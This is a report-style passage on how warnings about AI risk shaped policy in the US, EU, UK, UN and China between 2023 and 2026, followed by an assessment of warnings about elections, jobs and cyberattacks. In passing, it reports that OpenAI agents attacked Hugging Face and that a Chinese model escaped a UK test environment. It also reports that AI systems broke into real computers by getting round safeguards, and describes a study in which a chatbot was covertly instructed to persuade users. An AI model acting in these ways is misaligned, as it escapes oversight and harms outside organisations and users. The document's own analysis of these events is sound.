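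### What the Mythos disclosure changed in Washington

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, and said it would not release the model to the public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that ten days after the disclosure, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was preparing to question Amodei about the model.

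By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in checking new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's first weeks, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government approve AI models the way it approves medicines. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

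The effort then slowed because officials disagreed and Trump's summit with China took up their time, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of leading technology companies, but the White House cancelled the ceremony at the last minute because he and his advisers had doubts and technology executives objected. A leaked draft had given the government up to 90 days to examine a model. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

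Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to improve the government's cyber defences and set up a Treasury-led centre to coordinate fixing software flaws. It also gave them 60 days to design a voluntary system through which companies could show the government their most capable models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

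The order refers only to "new national security considerations" and does not name Mythos or Anthropic, but the reasons for it are fairly clear from the reporting. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI* cites a *New York Times* account that dates the change of course to the release of Mythos. It also reports that officials feared the political consequences of a damaging cyberattack carried out with AI. White House staff briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, and executives' objections helped to weaken the final version.

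There are three other possible explanations. According to *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one source told Axios that a plan for the Pentagon to test AI before other parts of government used it was in the works before Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities, so officials would probably have become alarmed within weeks even if Anthropic had kept quiet. David Sacks, the strongest opponent of regulation in the White House, had also stepped back from daily work on AI policy, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how influence passed to a wider group of officials. His absence may have made it easier for the alarmed officials to prevail, but unlike the disclosure, it does not explain why they were alarmed in April or why the order is almost entirely about hacking.

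CSIS argued that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach of the administration", because companies could refuse to take part and most of the big developers already let the Commerce Department test their models. That judgement fits the text of the order, but not what the government did ten days later.

### Export controls and the unpublished framework

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with safeguards for general use. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way round the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they told him to speak to Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes the next day to fix the problem or withdraw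 the model. The department then banned the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 without permission. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline that evening.

This was the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The immediate cause was a flaw that Amazon's researchers discovered, but Anthropic's own warnings probably made officials take it more seriously. The company had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for the public. Officials were unmoved when it then called the flaw narrow and said that people could get similar results from other models. A lawyer at LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not written the export laws for software used over the internet.

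The government let the models return after working with Anthropic on their security. In the meantime, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model widely in July, after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the government was now licensing models in practice. The group is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its reasoning is sound, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor's product off the market in one evening will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

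The White House finished the voluntary system by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials showed it to more than a dozen companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Five Democratic senators asked what standards the government was using. By 10 September it had still published none of the system's contents (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

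Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it cites any warning. The known details suggest a narrow response. Under the June order, a model qualifies for review based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, not on whether it might deceive its makers or help build its successor. 高 reports that officials also left out open-weight models for now. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the system could miss dangers if important developers declined to join or 30 days proved too short.

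### Bills, a second pledge and a task force

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face led to new bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their models. The House also has the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which the Center for American Progress sees as another early attempt at rules for the most capable models. Both bills are still proposals. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier, when critics could still call the danger imaginary.

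Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it is also only a bill. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its main prohibition resembles the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, so campaigners' influence is easier to see in this bill than in any other federal measure. The bill also forbids systems with certain "precursor" traits, which would make it harder for a company to claim that its model is not yet superintelligent. *Reason* magazine objects that this provision would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

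On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised independent audits, internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that agreement on a law was "elusive".

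The promises were more specific than those of July 2023, particularly about what happens inside a company, but after three years of warnings the federal government was again relying on companies to keep them voluntarily.

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement came less than a month after the September warnings and less than a week after the meeting with the companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. But Trump presented the force mainly as a way to keep America ahead in AI, which has little to do with either the warnings or the meeting. The News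 International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not say what powers it would have.

### Whether incidents did the work

A sceptic could argue that the warnings had no effect on federal policy and that officials acted only in response to events. The table lists what came shortly before each policy.

| Policy | Main prompt | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Warnings | Promises without penalties |
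| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Warnings and earlier work on AI | Repealed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Warnings | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Warnings | Law, in force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Warnings | Law from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Warnings and the earlier state laws | Law from January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Mythos disclosure | In force, voluntary for companies |
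| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Flaw in Fable 5's safeguards | Models back on the market |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Warnings and the attack | Bill |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Warnings and the attack | Promises without penalties |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Warnings and the attack | Announcement without stated powers |

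Sceptics who doubt that the warnings had much influence are largely right about the Trump administration. It ignored or mocked three years of open letters, then considered requiring approval for models, as for medicines, within weeks of learning what Mythos could do. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, but none of the federal measures limits how fast companies may make their models more capable.

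The explanation does not fit the states, because California and New York passed their laws before Mythos and before any AI agent had attacked an outside company. Those two laws and Illinois's SB 315 are the only measures in the table that have become statutes. Warnings led to these laws slowly, through sponsors, a veto and a second attempt, but a governor cannot quickly withdraw them.

The attack on Hugging Face alone does not fully explain the federal response either. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, but the companies did not sign anything new at the White House until ten weeks later. In that time Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay and the press covered little else about AI. If the attack alone had been enough, the response would probably have come sooner. The attack and the warnings came too close together to separate their effects, but the warnings at least kept people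 talking about the attack.

Mythos is also a weak example for the sceptic, because nobody had used it to attack anyone. Officials learned of the danger from Anthropic, so the disclosure was itself a warning. Officials who would not act on earlier arguments about future models acted on this warning, which they could check by testing the model. The National Security Agency was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in the government's own software.

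### Whether early warnings helped or backfired

Defenders of the early warnings say the warnings left officials better prepared to act when the evidence came. The Commerce Department's testing centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models. The Trump administration renamed the centre but kept it. When alarm spread in spring 2026, the government already had people who knew how to test a frontier model, and it could extend existing agreements to other companies. Axios notes that many of the ideas officials were discussing that May had appeared in Biden's order, and the Congressional Research Service finds similar tasks in the two orders.

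This argument is good on the legal tools available to the government but weaker on its will to use them. The ban of 12 June, the most forceful federal act, used export powers that had nothing to do with the 2023 warnings.

The opposite view is that the warnings came too early and made later action harder. Rules against dangers that nobody could yet demonstrate looked like an attack on a promising industry. Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's "dangerous" order, and Vance contrasted his position with the safety movement's in Paris. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" while the company was supporting state regulation. Amodei partly agrees, writing that laws passed in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most important risks.

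The warnings were not the only cause of the backlash. The order that repealed Biden's AI policy also cancelled dozens of his other orders, on subjects from immigration to climate change, so Trump might well have repealed the policy even if nobody had mentioned extinction. More than a year before Mythos, the repeal ended the duty to report safety tests, so the government depended on Anthropic's willingness to tell it about the model. In California, the backlash set the campaigners back a year and lost them most of SB 1047's penalties. The backlash's most ambitious product, the ten-year moratorium, received only one vote in the Senate.

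## What the warnings changed outside the United States

By late 2026, many of the plainest official statements about AI's dangers came from governments outside the United States. The four tests used for American policy also work for these governments' policies, and are easier to apply because several foreign leaders quoted the warnings openly. Fewer of those leaders imposed binding rules on companies in their own countries.

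### Britain and the Bletchley summit

A week after the pause letter, Britain's government published a plan to divide responsibility for AI among its existing regulators. Eight weeks later, on 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reports that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and how countries might cooperate on safety. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Members of the European Parliament had already asked for one in April.

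In a speech that October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, though he told people not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He had already put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI", in charge of a £100 million AI taskforce. The money predated the May meeting, and ministers had originally intended it partly to build up British AI, so the warnings did more to change the taskforce's purpose than to create it.

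At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). It describes catastrophic harm that could be deliberate or accidental, and that could come from "unintended issues of control". Companies that build unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, according to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. But the governments only "encourage" those companies to be open about their plans, and the declaration has no penalties.

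Sunak used the summit to turn Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Both men had warned about AI and now led publicly backed work on it, which is stronger evidence of the warnings' influence than anything in the declaration.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or free speech. The subjects Kyle dropped concerned present harms, and the institute still tests whether models escape control, though many people took the new name as a retreat from safety. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of one of the institute's test environments. But the institute cannot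 compel a company to hand over a model. In its 2024 manifesto Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have shaped the original text. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants.

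The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, which people can put to thousands of uses. National governments began discussing such rules in 2022, which is why OpenAI was already lobbying over GPT-3 that September. The pause letter helped advance the idea. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied with their own letter. They found some of the pause letter's statements alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", another name for general-purpose models. Parliament voted for such rules in June. Few laws are so clearly linked to the pause letter, because the people who replied to it were also writing the law.

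Lobbying nearly undid this. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct. Two promising AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued that strict rules would stop them catching up with their American competitors. The negotiators compromised in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to provide technical documentation and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, also have to test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

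The preamble to the final text lists models that copy themselves among the possible dangers, and repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" word for word. Bengio then helped lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

In 2026 the European Union delayed other parts of the Act. According to a July report in The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting on 2 December 2026.

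The EU AI Act's duties on frontier models have applied since August 2025, but people unfairly rejected by a hiring program must wait until the end of 2027 for its main protections. Those protections were delayed because businesses complained about the cost, European leaders worried about falling behind, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. Critics of extinction warnings could fairly point to this outcome, although the reasons for the delay had little to do with extinction.

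### From safety to investment

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, also focused on AI safety, as Bletchley had. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company would set its own level. Anthropic's retreat from its own pledge suggests that companies may not keep such promises once doing so becomes difficult. South Korea later passed an AI law, in force since January 2026, that includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation.

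France named the third summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron opened it by announcing €109 billion in planned investment in French AI. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little about catastrophic risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, safety was one of seven themes, alongside economic growth and poorer countries' access to computing power.

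Each host chose a subject that suited it. France had Mistral to promote and nuclear electricity to sell to data centres, and India wanted AI that its own people could use. Trump's return to office had also ended the American support that the Bletchley summit had under Biden. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which persuaded many Europeans that they could still compete. ChatGPT had also been public for more than two years without a disaster. That was a poor reason to relax, because the gravest warnings were about later models, but it made investment easier to justify to voters than restraint.

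### Red lines and the Paris Call

While governments talked about investment, campaigners turned to the United Nations. On 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual meeting, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers, including the French safety group CeSIA, suggested banning AI that controls nuclear weapons or copies itself without permission. A ban on particular acts ought to be easier to accept than a pause, since it leaves companies free to develop everything else. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

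A year after that appeal, incidents brought safety back to governments' attention. Norway and Finland led a statement that twenty countries and the European Commission had signed by 21 September 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries a day later. The signatories included Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. The leaders referred to AI systems that had got round safeguards and broken into real computers, and cited "leading scientists and executives" who warned that development could outpace control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the measures they wanted, including mandatory tests before release. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together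 when models cross a dangerous threshold.

Macron hosted the next attempt on 9 November. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security went further than earlier declarations in that companies signed it as well as governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list includes Google, Meta, China or the United States, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

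The developers promised that they would be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack began in a company's own tests. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and both groups promised to share information about serious incidents.

Other promises are weaker than they sound. The September statement called for mandatory tests, whereas in Paris the developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could sign that without changing anything. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak, and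 the Call contains no common limit on risk. Macron probably had to accept softer wording to get the companies' signatures.

Countries found it easier to agree on protecting children. At the same Paris forum, dozens joined a separate French declaration on the subject, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

### The request to the United Nations

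In June 2023, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and "loudest from the developers who designed it". He soon appointed an advisory body on AI, though he had already proposed one in 2020. Its advice led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Neither can give orders to companies, but the panel is meant to give every country the same evidence, and every country has a voice in the Dialogue.

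On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He also asked countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. A first step could be to agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

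The next day the UN secretary-general told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held manufacturers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes him calling AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe".

A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and a White House official had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. Poorer countries may also want something in return. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and poorer countries at the summit asked for shared regional pools of computer chips. A framework that only restricted AI would offer these countries little, because few of them have frontier models.

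### China's rules and the Qiushi essay

China began regulating generative AI before most countries. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the state before it offers the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. This requirement is similar to the licensing Altman had asked the US Senate for, but the assessments deal largely with political content. The assessments grew out of earlier Chinese rules on algorithms, so the Western warnings had little influence on them.

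China's official concern about losing control of AI is more recent. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a safety framework of September 2024. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Six months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, had met in Beijing and called for a red line against AI that copies itself without approval. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the scientists had some influence.

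The regulator's 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario. A still newer version warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

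The strongest statement came in *Qiushi* on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026) warns that AI could threaten human survival. The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It was evidently deliberate, because the journal's website reprinted the sentence eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

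The Chinese essay calls for red lines that nobody may cross and "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, but does not propose slowing down. It says countries that distrust one another should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Amodei had also put the easy agreements first, with a slowdown last. The essay blames the lack of trust on export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, a plain reference to the United States.

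Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on extinction to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that some readers may still take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Other evidence is mixed. After meeting Xi, Trump said on 20 November that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, published an interview that Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* reprints under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's. Another state newspaper, *Global Times*, attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely.

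All this makes it hard to argue that China would always refuse to slow down because its leaders do not see the danger. They have planned in writing for a loss of control since 2024. The registration system also lets them keep a model from the public, so if they decided to restrain their companies, they could probably act faster than Washington. But while they have promised to control AI, they have said nothing about how fast it should develop. Officials who believe that Chinese engineers can control a fast-growing system have no reason to accept a slower one.

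### Why some warnings produced only declarations

Governments created institutions when a warning called for something they could start on their own. Britain could hire people to test models without other countries' agreement. The UN panel did need a vote, but countries could support it without giving anything up. Nobody imposed the pause letter's moratorium, which required every leading company to stop. But the letter also called for outside testing and safety research, and within eight months Britain had a public institute that did much of this work.

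Warnings that called for rivals to restrain themselves together have so far led to voluntary declarations. A government gives up little by signing one, and the wording tends to get weaker as more of those it would restrain sign on. Alarm about real incidents has not yet changed this. Leaders cited AI break-ins when they wrote to the world in September 2026, but by November they had obtained only another voluntary text.

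The AI Act is the main exception, and it owes much to lucky timing. A bill was already before the European Parliament when the pause letter appeared, so members could add to a law that was going to pass anyway. The campaigners for red lines had no such bill and were asking all the world's governments to negotiate an agreement from nothing in fifteen months.

Later declarations also build on these institutions. The Paris Call, for example, asks for evaluations that countries can compare, and looks for help to an international network that grew out of the safety institutes founded after Bletchley.

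## Whether events have borne the warnings out

The leaders who called in September 2026 for mandatory tests could point to AI systems that had already broken into real computers. Most earlier warnings were about things that had not happened yet, but by December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, enough time had passed to check some of them.

### How to score a warning

Checking whether a warning came true requires a date, an observable outcome, and a comparison with what would have happened without AI. "AI could disrupt work" has none of these, so it can never turn out false. "AI will push unemployment above 10% by 2030" has a date and an outcome, but a recession could have the same effect, so someone would still have to estimate how much of the rise AI had caused.

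Many warnings are only about what AI *could* do. These need two scores, one for whether AI gained the ability and one for whether anyone was harmed. Researchers can often test for the ability long before any harm occurs.

A harm that did not occur may have been prevented. Before 2000, engineers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and very little failed on 1 January 2000. Defenders of the warnings credit the repairs. But Italy and other countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, which suggests that the danger was smaller than many had feared. Prevention is likewise a poor explanation for the absence of an AI harm if that harm is also absent where nobody took precautions.

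### Propaganda and elections

Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he was especially worried about AI persuading voters and spreading disinformation tailored to each of them, with an election due the next year. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. These warnings could be tested in 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections.

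In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But studies of that year's elections found few such fakes and no sign that they had changed a result. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European elections. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers identified, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure.

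Prevention may explain part of this, since American regulators banned AI-generated voices in automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident. But it cannot explain all of it, because anyone could still make a fake picture cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that cheap fakes were available long before AI, and that people's willingness to believe propaganda limits its effect.

The warning about persuasion has held up much better as a claim about what AI can do. According to AEI, an American think tank, a study in *Nature* found that six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that seven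 leading models outperformed campaign advertisements, in experiments with 19,145 people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was reliably more persuasive, even though the humans could choose their subjects, research them in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. It also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did. AI's advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

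All these participants had agreed to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

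| Treatment | Change on a three-question scale | Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from no effect. The hidden persuasion failed mostly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot had seen it mention the subject, although the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. The share rose to 60% after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site.

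Chatbots can change political opinions, but only if people want to talk politics with them. A company that made its chatbot raise politics more often would reach more people, but Velez and colleagues expect that users would notice and object. Their experiment covered one policy that few Americans feel strongly about, and it measured opinions rather than votes. It is still the best evidence so far against the fear that a chatbot could quietly swing an election.

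### Jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Because the forecast allows up to five years, it cannot be proved wrong before May 2030.

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects on jobs, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

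The estimated effect of AI on call-centre employment depends on what would have happened without it. If employment would otherwise have kept growing by 2% a year, it is now about 10% lower than it would have been, nearly twice the fall that Revelio measured. But companies were also moving customers to websites and apps, so employment might have stopped growing even without AI. Employment also hasn't fallen everywhere. The Philippine industry association says its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, November 2026).

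In 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American job market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The same year, economists at Stanford used payroll records to find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Both findings can be right, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force. Higher interest rates also hurt technology companies in those years, and the Stanford economists could only partly separate that effect from AI's.

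The warning about jobs is therefore partly confirmed for some kinds of work and unconfirmed for the economy as a whole. Both American studies predate most of the advances of 2026, the year AI agents began to finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

### Cyberattacks and Mythos

In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known software flaws, which would increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest fixes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform hacking within months.

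The warning appeared unfounded until late November, when the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November.

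The apparent contradiction is probably explained by the time attacks take to come to light. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October but confirmed it only on 19 November. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

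The NCSC's forecast was right about direction and timing, but it is unclear how large the rise was or how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI mainly made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals.

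In April 2026, Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable system than the tools most criminals were using. Some people thought the company was exaggerating. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a reader of Anthropic's documents who said "it smells overhyped to me" and complained that outsiders could not test the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had earlier made an alarming video about Mythos, put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

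In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, since an attacker needs both. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

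The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their own software, so the increase may reflect more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

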